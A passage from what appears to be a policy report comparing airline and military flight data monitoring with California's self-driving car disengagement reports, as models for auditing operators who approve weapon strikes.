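Section 13.401 doesn't restrict employers, however. Pilots' protection from their own airline comes from a union agreement or company policy. The FAA's model plan includes a promise that no pilot will face discipline because of the programme's data. This promise is broader than the regulation because it has no exception for deliberate acts. The FAA's order *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) prevents public disclosure of the information the agency receives, but another section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) allows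 the FAA to disclose it for a criminal investigation or prosecution.

In practice, de-identification probably protects pilots more than any of these rules does. The FAA normally receives totals without names, and a deliberate act by one crew is very hard to see in a total. The airline deletes the link to the crew within days. Losing that link does little harm in a programme that exists to correct training and procedures, but it would be a serious defect in a record of attacks, because someone investigating an alleged crime months later has to know who approved the strike. Altmann's proposed record would keep the operator's name, so it could not protect operators in the same way.

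### Pooling data across airlines

One airline may fly to an airport too rarely to notice that an approach procedure there causes trouble. Pooling data from many airlines solves this, and lets each airline compare how often it has problems with how often the others do. In the United States, the FAA and the industry set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme in 2007. The non-profit MITRE Corporation holds the airlines' data, and a joint board of government and industry members oversees the studies.

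Data4Safety, the European counterpart, combines flight data with safety reports, air traffic surveillance and weather data. The EU's aviation safety agency coordinates it, and its voluntary members include airlines, manufacturers, national authorities and pilots. It began technical work in 2016.

Pooling airlines' data works only if their figures are comparable. Commenters on the FAA's 2001 rule argued that the agency could not meaningfully combine airlines' statistics because airlines defined events differently. The FAA replied that it had a statistical method to allow for the differences. Data4Safety's approach is more convincing because it applies one definition of each event to the flight data themselves. Even so, the FAA cautioned in its 2004 guidance against drawing conclusions from the totals without knowing an airline's routes, aircraft and procedures in detail.

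Outsiders can see much less. Data4Safety has published its full definition of an unstable approach, so anyone can criticise the method, but its guidance omits how many of the 1.4 million flights met it. The same reluctance to publish rates would probably affect a pool of engagement records, with military secrecy added to commercial confidentiality.

### Does monitoring make flying safer?

Some of the clearest public figures come from business jets rather than airlines. *Safety in Numbers* (Darby, 2010) reports that the rate of unstable approach events among participants in a programme run by the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation fell from 12.8% in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009. The programme was small, with about 200 flights a quarter at first and 27 aircraft by the end of 2009, but the fall is too large to be due to chance.

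It is much harder to say what caused the fall. By late 2009 the programme covered about six times as many flights per quarter as in its early days, so most of the later flights probably came from aircraft that weren't in the original sample. Darby reports no comparison group and doesn't tie the fall to a particular change in training. Some components also got worse between 2008 and 2009. Minor exceedances for a high rate of descent on final approach rose by 38%, while late flap selections fell by 35%. The data are consistent both with monitoring having helped a lot and with safer operators having joined.

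Evidence on training has similar problems. Dubois's *Safety Experts Quantify Effect Of New Pilot Training Approach* describes a large drop in runway safety events at one fast-growing airline, but it draws on a graphic from a company that provides the training.

Accidents are too rare to use for measuring whether monitoring works, though they would be the most convincing outcome. If one flight in two million ended in a serious accident and monitoring prevented a fifth of these accidents, researchers would need about 700 million flights with monitoring and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is decades of the world's airline traffic, during which aircraft, warning systems and training would all change.

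Comparing airlines with and without programmes wouldn't solve the problem either. In 2001 twelve American operators had programmes, and nearly all were major airlines, which also had more money and larger training departments than the rest. Where monitoring is compulsory, as in Britain, there is no unmonitored group to compare with.

The FAA has been careful about claiming that monitoring routine flights prevents accidents. In 2004 it wrote that wide adoption "could have significant potential" to reduce accident rates, and that putting a dollar value on the accidents prevented was almost impossible. It repeated the quoted phrase in 2026 when it justified continuing to collect the airlines' summaries. Airlines with long-running programmes told the agency that monitoring had prevented serious incidents and accidents. They know their operations well, but they can't directly confirm that an accident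 would have happened without monitoring.

Monitoring very probably reduces risk, because it finds hazards that nobody reported and airlines can fix many of them cheaply. The available figures can't separate its effect from that of better aircraft, warning systems and training, so its share of the improvement in aviation safety is unknown.

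## The same monitoring in air forces

The US armed forces have their own version of the airlines' programmes, Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance (MFOQA), which follows much the same cycle. Some of the crews it covers fly armed aircraft, so it is a useful test of how much routine scrutiny a fighting force will accept.

Segura's *Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance* counts 14 US Air Force fleets in the programme, with more than 2,200 aircraft. Each month they supply 3.7 terabytes of data from more than 37,000 flights. Most of the fleets are transports, tankers and trainers, but the programme also covers F-15 and F-16 fighters, the B-1B bomber, the AC-130J gunship and the MQ-9, a drone that can carry missiles. An Air Force Safety Center web page with the same title gives 2,600 aircraft, 22,000 flights and 6.5 terabytes.

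Neither page has a date. The first set of figures gives about 17 flights per aircraft a month and the second gives between 8 and 9, so the two counts probably come from different years or use different definitions. By either count, the Air Force monitors tens of thousands of flights a month.

### Origins and rules

The programme grew out of a campaign against accidents. In May 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld called for the services to halve preventable accidents within two years. He later called for a 75% cut in the worst accidents by September 2008. Aviation Today reported in early 2006 that the Navy had reduced its rate of such accidents by 20% and the Marine Corps by 46%, mostly by returning to basics and paying more attention to risk. Navy officials doubted that this would be enough to meet the 75% target, and saw flight data as a way to reduce human error. In an October 2005 memo,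 the Pentagon told the services to implement MFOQA.

The Department of Defense's DoDI 6055.19, *Aviation Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment Programs (AHIRAPs)* (2017), replaced the memo. It covers a system for crews to report hazards and their own errors, a programme of cockpit observers, and MFOQA. The Pentagon amended it in 2018, and Naval Safety Command's *M 3750.6* cites a version from June 2019, so some of the 2017 wording may have changed.

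The Air Force's rules are in an instruction called DAFI 91-225. Air Mobility Command (2026), which is responsible for transport and tanker aircraft, publishes it with additions for its own crews.

### Who sees the data

Air Force units upload flight data to the programme's server, or software collects the files from existing Air Force databases. The Safety Center's analysts, who are former instructor and evaluator pilots working under contract, check the files and report on trends. They send routine results to command staff in safety, operations, training, maintenance and engineering. At Air Mobility Command, squadron training offices receive a monthly analysis, and crews can read the results for their aircraft type on the electronic devices they carry in the cockpit.

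The files contain no names, but a command can match them with its records of who flew. If an analyst at Air Mobility Command needs to ask a crew about an event, the head of the branch that runs the programme must approve. The analyst then contacts the aircraft's commander directly, and only the analyst and the branch head know why.

*So, What Can I Do With MFOQA Analysis?* (Krouse, 2022) describes a case in which the software flagged several attempts by KC-135 tanker crews to take off with the speedbrake handle out of its proper position. An analyst contacted one of the crews, who were convinced that the handle had been in place. Maintenance staff tested the sensor and found it defective, and the analysts removed the event from their database. An analyst who judged the crew from the data, without talking to them, would have blamed them for a mistake they hadn't made.

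This arrangement protects crews less than the airlines' version does. The pilots' union usually chooses an airline's gatekeeper, whereas the military equivalent works for the same organisation as the commanders who could punish the crew. The Air Force also keeps both the flight data and the names, though in separate records, so someone with access to both can identify a crew long after an airline would have deleted the link.

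### The ban on punishment

DAFI 91-225 bars commanders from using the data to monitor individuals' performance, downgrade their qualifications or discipline them. The ban covers everything from a letter of counselling to a court case. Commanders may still order extra training, which doesn't count as punishment under the instruction.

The protection ends if the data suggest an "intentional disregard for safety" or if someone has deliberately made a false statement. The Air Force's definition of intentional disregard covers a conscious decision that knowingly and unreasonably increases risk. It also covers a conscious departure from manuals and directives, unless the purpose was to protect people, equipment or the flight. Whoever applies the definition has to consider whether someone with similar training and skill would have done the same in the same situation. If the suspicion holds up, the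 Safety Center stops analysing the event but may give the raw data to an investigator.

These rules fit a pilot who misjudges an approach better than an operator who carelessly approves a target. An operator who stopped reading the screen because the software was nearly always right might never have consciously decided to take a risk. Under the Air Force's definition, the data probably still couldn't be used to discipline the operator, even if that inattention had contributed to a civilian's death.

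### Is the programme mandatory?

The Air Force's two web pages appear to disagree about whether MFOQA is mandatory. The Safety Center's page describes DoDI 6055.19 as a mandate for all fleets in all services. On the other page, Segura writes that MFOQA is "not a mandatory program" and encourages the offices that manage each type of aircraft to join.

A Pentagon instruction requires the services to implement Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance (MFOQA), but lets them exclude an existing type of aircraft if a cost-benefit analysis supports doing so. In the Air Force, the general in charge of the command responsible for that aircraft signs a memo explaining the decision.

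The analysis is a simple scorecard. The U.S. Air Force's *Guidance Memorandum to AFI 91-225, Aviation Safety Programs* (2019) gives each type of aircraft between 1 and 10 points on five criteria. In this example for the A-10 attack aircraft, the cost and accident rates come from the worked figures in DAFI 91-225, which use data from 1998 to 2007, while the remaining service life and the cost of joining are invented:

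| Criterion | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one aircraft | $13 million | 1 |
| Remaining service life | 8 years | 2 |
| Deaths per 100,000 flight hours | 0.43 | 2 |
| Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 1.2 | 3 |
| Cost of joining the programme | $30 million | 3 |
| **Total** | | **11** |

A total of 12 or less means that the costs probably outweigh the benefits, so the Air Force could exclude this fleet. If joining cost only $3 million, the fleet would get 10 points on the last criterion and 18 overall, which is in the 13 to 19 range where the memo calls for more research. A total above 19 means that the programme should be worthwhile.

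The scorecard measures what the Air Force could lose in accidents. A drone usually gets the minimum score for deaths because nobody is on board, and no criterion counts the people its weapons might kill by mistake. These criteria are reasonable for a flight safety programme but would be a poor way to decide which weapons need auditing.

DAFI 91-225 is also looser than the Pentagon's instruction. A command can stay out even when the analysis suggests that the programme would be worthwhile, as long as it gives a reason. Some fleets can't take part because the Safety Center accepts only those that can routinely supply unclassified flight data. Segura's list omits the F-22, F-35 and B-2 without explanation, though secrecy may be part of the reason.

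The Pentagon requires the necessary recording equipment only on new drones in Group 3 or above of its size classification. This leaves out the smallest drones, including many of the cheap ones that armed forces now use for attacks.

### The Navy's version

The Navy planned a less centralised system, in which squadrons would analyse their own flights, including at sea. Aviation Today described early trials with helicopters and F/A-18 fighters. At a helicopter training squadron in San Diego, the data showed a tail-rotor gearbox drifting out of tolerance. The squadron's usual test equipment, which mechanics fitted only every 175 flight hours, would have missed it. The commanding officer grounded the helicopter and credited the data with saving a $20 million aircraft and possibly its crew of three.

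In another case from the same squadron, a pilot reported that the main rotor's speed had fallen outside its limits during a test after maintenance. The replay showed that the pilot hadn't moved the controls far enough for the test to be valid, and a second flight went normally. The pilot had reported the result honestly but was wrong about the cause, and only a record of the control movements could show the mistake.

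The Navy was less concerned than the airlines with hiding names. In 2006 an official said there was "no intent to strike the names" and that tracking individual pilots was a possibility. The Department of the Navy's *DON Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance* (2011), a privacy notice, gives the system's purpose as "to track pilot and aircrew performance during flights" in order to find hazards before they cause accidents. The Navy deletes personal information from local databases after 90 days and destroys its records of routine operations and training flights after seven years.

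The Pentagon's instruction bans monitoring people in order to downgrade their qualifications, but it doesn't clearly forbid monitoring their performance for other purposes. The Air Force bans using the data to monitor individuals' performance at all. The Navy's 90-day period is long by airline standards, but it might be too short for the delayed audits of attacks that Altmann proposes.

### The Army's missing programme

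On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Safety Data and SMS Presentation* (2026) reports that the Army had no flight data monitoring programme for its helicopters and was therefore unaware that they were exceeding altitude limits. The Army's safety reporting system contained no reports of near misses around the airport.

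According to Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, radar showed that helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of arriving or departing aeroplanes an average of 5.6 times a month between 2018 and 2025. Not all were Army helicopters, but an Army representative told investigators it would have been valuable to know when Army aircraft had set off airliners' collision warnings.

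By then the Pentagon's order to implement MFOQA was almost 20 years old. The Army may have formally excluded its helicopters or may not have acted, but nobody was monitoring them. Of all the evidence on the military programmes, this shows most clearly that an order to monitor is not proof that monitoring happens. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (ALPA, 2026), an article from the airline pilots' union, notes that the NTSB listed the Army's incomplete safety management system among the factors that contributed to the collision and recommended flight data monitoring for Army helicopters. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (mid-2026), Homendy complained that many of the safety gaps behind the accident remained, but did not say what the Army had done.

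The FAA, unlike the Army, had plenty of data and still missed the danger. Its software produced 874 reports of potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, although pilots and controllers had reported close calls. Homendy attributes this to subjective reviews that focused on whether people had followed regulations. A weapons auditor who checked only whether operators had followed procedure could miss dangers in the same way.

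Until 2023, supervisors in the airport's control tower had to log when and why they gave one controller responsibility for both helicopters and aeroplanes. The NTSB concluded that dropping this requirement made supervisors less likely to think about the risks. This is the investigators' judgement, not an experimental result, but it suggests that asking an operator to enter a reason for approving a target might encourage some thought as well as leave evidence.

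### Allied air forces

The public American documents contain very little about allies. The Safety Center's page describes flight data analysis as common in many countries' armed forces, and mentions that the US Air Force analyses data for countries that buy American military equipment. The Pentagon's instruction tells the services to arrange to share information with foreign military partners. The documents don't name these countries or describe their rules, so they don't show whether Britain, Canada, other NATO members or Australia monitor armed aircraft, or what protection they give their crews.

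### Keeping the data from the public

American citizens can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. In December 2011 Congress allowed the Secretary of Defense to withhold MFOQA data from such requests. Under section 2254a of title 10 of the U.S. Code's *Data files of military flight operations quality assurance systems*, the Secretary has to determine in writing that:

- the information is sensitive and concerns military aircraft, units or aircrew;
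- the public interest in disclosing it does not outweigh the case for withholding it.

If the two sides of the second test balance, the Secretary can keep the information secret. The exemption covers raw data and any analysis based on them. Each exemption requires a determination with a written explanation, and anyone can ask to see both the determination and the explanation. The 2015 version of the Air Force's instruction describes these decisions as case by case and notes that the Secretary had delegated them to a senior Pentagon administrator.

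Publishing the reasons for secrecy while protecting the data would also be a sensible rule for engagement records. But the official who weighs the public interest works for the department that wants to withhold the data, and the statute gives an outside auditor no right to see the data. The statute covers only requests from the public, so it doesn't prevent the Pentagon from showing the data to an investigator.

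### Flying and the use of weapons

MFOQA is a programme for monitoring flying. The Pentagon defines it as the analysis of "aircraft system and flight performance data". Neither the Pentagon's instruction on MFOQA nor the chapters and glossary of DAFI 91-225 contain any rule about analysing weapons release or the choice of targets.

The Pentagon's monitoring instruction has no special rule for combat sorties. It excludes some aircraft, such as those under test and those belonging to flying clubs, but as written it covers a combat sortie by an F-16 or MQ-9. The data from that sortie may not reach an analyst, however, because the Safety Center depends on unclassified files. The Navy's planners expected from the start to separate classified mission data from the rest.

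Analysts could probably monitor weapons release to some extent. Krouse writes that they can look for almost anything the aircraft records. If the recorder stored each release, the software could flag it along with the aircraft's height and speed. But analysts would learn little from this about whether the attack was justified. If the drone in the truck case circled steadily and fired within its technical limits, its flight data would look faultless even if the truck was carrying pipes.

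The limits would also be hard to choose. A Navy engineer told Aviation Today that it is much harder to define acceptable flying in combat than on an airline route, because military aircraft may fly extreme manoeuvres. Defining an acceptable targeting decision would be harder still, because whether a decision is acceptable depends on what the operator knew as well as how the aircraft moved.

The cockpit observer programme in the same instructions comes closer to recording how people supervise machines. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits in on a flight and silently notes the hazards, the crew's errors and how the crew dealt with them. Air Mobility Command sends observers on real missions worldwide, including in the Middle East, and each observer watches 12 to 14 flights over six to eight weeks. An observer can notice that a pilot has stopped checking the instruments,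 which no flight recorder would show. However, these missions involve transport, refuelling and airdrops, not attacks. The aircraft's commander can also refuse an observer, and crews may well be more careful when someone is watching.

MFOQA shows that a large air force can routinely analyse data from armed aircraft and promise not to punish the crews. It is weaker evidence that a force would accept similar scrutiny of its attacks. Crews and commanders benefit directly from safer flying, whereas an audit of attacks would mainly protect people on the ground and could expose crews and commanders to blame.

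Commanders also decide what to do about the hazards that analysts find. If an airline leaves a hazard unfixed, the FAA can withdraw its approval, but the Pentagon's instruction allows a commander to accept a risk as necessary for the mission. If the same rule applied to targeting, a commander could learn that operators were spending less time approving each target every month and decide to do nothing.

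## Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

For about a decade, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published yearly reports of disengagements, the occasions during testing when a car's self-driving system or its test driver switched the system off. The test driver sits behind the wheel and takes over if something goes wrong, so the reports gave the public a count of how often people overrode the system. Airlines and air forces, by contrast, mostly keep the results of their monitoring private. The DMV abolished the reports in April 2026. By then, the companies that filed them and several independent experts agreed that the count was a poor guide to safety.

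### What companies had to report

California's legislature allowed testing with a driver in 2012, and the DMV's first testing rules followed in 2014. The legal definition of a disengagement was fairly narrow. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a company testing with a driver had to report that the autonomous mode had gone off only if:

- the technology had failed, and the car or the driver had detected the failure; or
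- safe operation required the driver to take manual control immediately.

Switching the system off at the end of a shift therefore didn't count as a disengagement. But when a driver took over because a cyclist looked unsteady, someone at the company had to decide whether safety had required it.

For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, who or what had started it (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and the cause in plain language. It also reported how many miles each car had driven autonomously each month. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists what the reports left out, including tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. They also left out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. The amount of deployment driving left out became very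 large. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). All the companies with testing permits together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

A typical entry might describe a test driver on a city street taking over because the car's planned path was too close to a parked van. This gives a rough idea of what the car did, but omits its speed, sensor data and exact planned path. The entry records that the driver took over, but not whether they braked or steered, or how quickly. It also omits what the driver could see and what the car's display showed, so a reader can't judge whether the takeover was necessary. If the driver had noticed nothing and the car had narrowly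 missed the van, there would have been no entry.

### The league tables

Journalists and campaigners soon began ranking companies by miles driven per disengagement. Consumer Watchdog's *California Robot Car Disengagement Reports Show Technology Not Ready for Safe Deployment* contrasted Waymo's 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles (one every 5,128 miles) with 178 in 3,125 miles (one every 18) for Delphi, a car parts maker. In early 2018, Consumer Watchdog's *Disengage, Disengage!* ranked Waymo first, with one every 5,595 miles, and named Faraday Future, which hadn't filed a report, as class dunce.

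The DMV wrote in 2026 that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* describes companies' complaints about the reports as an annual tradition, and quotes one chief executive who considered them "woefully inadequate" for judging whether a car was ready for commercial use.

Companies have an interest in discrediting disengagement figures that make them look bad, but people without that interest also criticised the figures. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in self-driving cars, called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" because they create perverse incentives. In a comment reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, he pointed out that a company could look good by registering in California and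 never testing there.

### What a federal study found

The US Department of Transportation tried to use the reports to learn why self-driving systems fail. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) analysed the 14,778 disengagements that companies reported for 2022 and 2023. Test drivers started 86% of them. Many of these takeovers were precautions, because companies told drivers to take over whenever they were in doubt.

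Most of the descriptions were copies of one another, and only 4% were distinct. Apple alone filed 73% of the reports for 2022 and 49% of those for 2023, while Bosch, which joined in 2023, wrote 45% of that year's distinct descriptions. With so few companies dominating the data, the apparent causes changed sharply from one year to the next. Faulty planning by the car fell from 30% of disengagements to 9%, and wrong predictions of other road users' behavior rose from 19% to 30%. Cars may have become better at planning, but Khan and colleagues also point to companies joining and leaving, and to changes in where they drove and how they described events.

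The problem was worse in an older study that they summarise. It began with 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018, but its researchers set aside about 147,000 because two companies had described every takeover by a driver as "operator takeover". This description is accurate but no more informative than "approved" in the drone's log.

Companies also used their own definitions of a reportable event. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened, and left out cases where the simulation ended harmlessly. This was defensible, because the rule covered takeovers that were necessary for safety. But Waymo's figure couldn't be fairly compared with that of a company that reported every takeover.

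### Three unknowns in one number

A shared definition would have helped, but the rate would still have been ambiguous. For takeovers by test drivers, it is roughly

reported rate = h × s + f

where h is the number of dangerous situations per mile, s is the share of them that the driver catches, and f is the number of precautionary takeovers per mile. The dangerous situations that nobody catches, h × (1 − s), don't appear in the report.

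Here are two invented fleets, with the rates given per 1,000 miles:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations (h) | 1 | 2 |
| Share the driver catches (s) | 95% | 50% |
| Precautionary takeovers (f) | 1 | 0 |
| **Reported disengagements** | **1.95** | **1.0** |
| **Missed dangerous situations** | **0.05** | **1.0** |

Fleet B's cars get into danger twice as often as fleet A's, and its drivers miss 20 times as many dangerous situations, yet fleet B would look almost twice as good in a league table. Most of the misses won't end in a crash, because another road user brakes or the car recovers, so the difference may not show up in crash records for a long time.

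Disengagement rates can also mislead when used to track one company over several years. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that drivers are likely to trust the software more and notice less as it improves. Suppose a company halves its dangerous situations from 2 to 1 per 1,000 miles, while the share its drivers catch falls from 90% to 50%. If drivers make no precautionary takeovers, the reported rate falls from 1.8 to 0.5 per 1,000 miles, which looks like a large improvement, but the rate of missed dangerous situations rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

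A falling disengagement rate also can't show that the latest software update is safe, because any update can make a car worse and the rate won't reflect this until the new failures occur. Zhao and colleagues do think that the trend is useful for planning further tests, and that engineers can learn a lot from studying individual disengagements as near misses.

Of the three unknowns, precautionary takeovers are the easiest to estimate, because engineers can replay the logs. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, did this for a research vehicle that drove 236 kilometres around Munich on 26 rides. An expert reviewed each of the 30 disengagements and put it into one of five categories:

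- a critical failure, where an accident was highly probable without the driver;
- a precaution against a real error from which the car would probably have recovered;
- a takeover needed only to avoid breaking a traffic rule;
- a deadlock, where the car had stopped safely but couldn't work out how to continue;
- a false positive, where the car was driving safely and legally.

Six of the 30 takeovers (20%) were false positives. In five of these, the car was approaching an object it had already detected. The driver probably doubted that it had, which Seegert and colleagues blame on a lack of feedback about the system's confidence. These takeovers were unnecessary because the car had detected the object, but they may have been sensible given what the driver knew.

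This record is much better than California's, although it relies on an expert's opinion and has no account from the drivers. The researchers suggest adding interviews, or short notes or audio recorded at the time. But they reviewed only moments when someone intervened, so they couldn't estimate the share of dangerous situations that the drivers caught. That would have required searching the rest of the driving for danger that nobody reacted to, or deliberately introducing faults. Whether a test driver was watching the road has to be measured separately. An override rate for weapons operators would leave the same three things unknown.

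### Easy miles and hard miles

The denominator of the rate causes as much trouble as the numerator. It measures exposure, meaning the number of miles, flights, orders or engagements over which events are counted. A mile on an empty freeway offers far fewer chances for a disengagement than a mile in a city centre.

Suppose two companies test identical cars, which need a takeover on average once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 500 miles in cities. The first company does 90% of its driving on freeways and the second does 90% in cities. Over 10,000 miles, the first will report about 2.9 disengagements and the second about 18.1. The second company's cars will look about six times worse only because they drive more in cities.

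The usual remedy is to calculate a separate rate for each type of road. California's reports didn't allow this, because companies gave the road type for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. Among the reports that gave a location, the share of disengagements on ordinary streets fell from about 60% in 2022 to 24% in 2023. The cars may have improved on streets, or the companies may have driven there less.

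Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use the disengagement reports as a leading example of data that a regulator collects for oversight and others mistake for a comparative test. This is a problem of validity, the degree to which a measure captures what people take it to measure. The comparison can be wrong even if every entry is accurate, because a fair comparison needs the same events, counted in the same way, over similar exposure and in similar conditions.

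Counting problems per opportunity is sometimes more useful than counting them per kilometre. The Munich car had trouble with 4 of the 316 traffic lights it encountered, or 1.3%. That figure is easier to apply to another route because it doesn't depend on how many lights the route has, though it still depends on the kinds of lights and the weather.

### What the measure rewarded

Investors and the press watched disengagement figures closely, so flaws in the measure could do harm. Starsky Robotics, which developed self-driving trucks, described an example in an article for HackerNoon. Early in its development, the company displayed miles per disengagement prominently on a status board, and managers made it clear that investors cared about the figure. The figure improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer went out in a truck and found that it still had problems. The safety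 driver, believing it was a favour to the company, had stopped disengaging unless the truck threatened other traffic.

In terms of the formula, the truck misbehaved as often as before, but the driver stepped in less often. The disengagement count could therefore become misleading without anyone being dishonest. This is only one anecdote, but companies rarely invent stories that make them look this bad.

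Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, argues in *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* that a company gets a worse disengagement figure if it tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble than if it tells them to intervene less readily. The figure also gets worse when a company starts testing in the rain, even if it is making excellent progress. Koopman imagines a driver who lets the car run a red light late at night because no one is around and a disengagement would worsen the company's figure.

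Koopman also objects to using simulation to decide which disengagements to report. If a company reports only cases where its simulated car hits something, it will leave out a case where the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch. Requiring companies to report any simulated pass closer than a set distance would address this, but each company would still be running its own simulation.

The best defence of the reports was that the public had nothing else. Consumer Watchdog's *Don't Let Robot Cars Go Out Of Control On California Roads* called them the only public source of information about the technology nationally, and other states where companies tested had no equivalent law. Koopman concedes that developers were so secretive that outsiders had no other measure of progress. The reports also had some value as a rough guide. Differences in routes and caution could easily explain a twofold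 or threefold gap between companies, but they are less likely to explain all of the nearly 300-fold gap between Waymo and Delphi. People could reasonably conclude from such figures that most of the cars still needed a driver, but not which cars were safe enough to do without one.

### How many miles would prove safety?

Disengagements were attractive partly because they are common, whereas deaths are so rare that a test fleet may never cause one. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

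Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of getting through the mile without one. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is R^n. To claim with confidence C that the true failure rate is below F, the fleet has to drive far enough that a car with a failure rate of F would have had only a 1 − C chance of such a clean record. Setting R^n equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the zero-failure formula:

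n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if it were the same as the human rate.

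For 95% confidence and rare failures, the formula is close to n = 3/F. California's new rules require a company to test an ordinary car with a driver for 50,000 miles before testing it without one. By that formula, driving that far without a crash would show only that the car crashes less than about once every 16,700 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles. The threshold can screen out very bad systems, but it can't establish that a car is as safe as a human driver. The DMV also asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe.

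Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the formula holds only if neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Companies update their software frequently, and strictly speaking each update restarts the count. On the other hand, the formula leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road.

Zhao, Strigini and colleagues developed a method that takes into account what engineers already know about a car's safety. If engineers are already 90% confident that a car's death rate is 100 times lower than the human rate, about 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that it is no worse than the human rate. If they then update the software, they need about 19 million more miles if they are 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, or 170 million more if they are only 80% sure. This method is more realistic,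 but its result depends heavily on the initial confidence, which has to come from good evidence.

### What replaced the reports

The California DMV removed disengagement reporting in the new rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had argued that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons that don't indicate a failure, and the department agreed.

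The DMV describes the old reporting duty more broadly than the regulation defined it. It writes that companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the regulation covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. The DMV may have been describing what companies did in practice, since many of them clearly did report precautionary interventions. If so, some of the noise in the reports arose because the DMV failed to make companies apply its own definition, and a new measure could have the same problem.

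The new rules gave companies 120 days to prepare for most of the replacements:

| Report | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degraded performance stops the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely |
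| Hard braking | In autonomous mode, the car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking at over 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more |
| Miles travelled | Every month of driving |
| Crash | Any crash in California that federal rules require the company to report |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer reports a suspected traffic violation by the car |

Companies must report hard braking only during testing, but they must report crashes, miles driven, system failures and immobilisations under deployment permits as well. The immobilisation reports close one of the largest gaps in the old system. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV had learned of immobilised cars only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times.

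The braking trigger works like an exceedance in flight data monitoring. Software can detect it without anyone deciding whether safety required a takeover, which makes it harder to manipulate. Braking at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, for half a second slows a car by only 2.5 m/s, so the car has to brake slightly harder or longer to reach the 3 m/s threshold. The DMV set the limits to avoid counting harmless manoeuvres. Sudden braking matters because drivers behind may hit the car. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022.

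But hard braking is sometimes necessary, and a count of hard stops doesn't show whether a car braked for a shadow or a child, although companies do have to report what type of object triggered the braking. The 35 mph limit also excludes many city streets, where pedestrians are most common. A company could also improve its figures by programming its cars to brake at 4.9 m/s² even when they should brake harder.

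The system failure report could be much narrower than the disengagement report. Suppose a car in working order misjudges where a cyclist is going, and the test driver takes over just in time. The old definition clearly covered this, but it isn't clear that it counts as a malfunction. Khan and colleagues describe a study of the 2021 reports that traced 69% of disengagements to limits in what the software could do and only 14% to faults. If companies read "malfunction" narrowly, most of the events that test drivers used to report will disappear from the record. The new definition also mentions degraded performance, so the DMV could insist on a broader reading.

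The department could previously respond to bad results only by suspending or revoking a permit. The rules now also let it limit fleet size, location, speed and the weather in which cars operate (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In November 2026 the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

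The new measures are mostly about the car, which suits a regulator preparing for driverless vehicles but leaves less evidence about human oversight. The old reports at least recorded every takeover required for safety and who initiated it. Under the new rules, there may be no public record when a test driver takes over to correct the car's mistake, or when one fails to notice a danger.

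## Monitoring drivers who supervise automation

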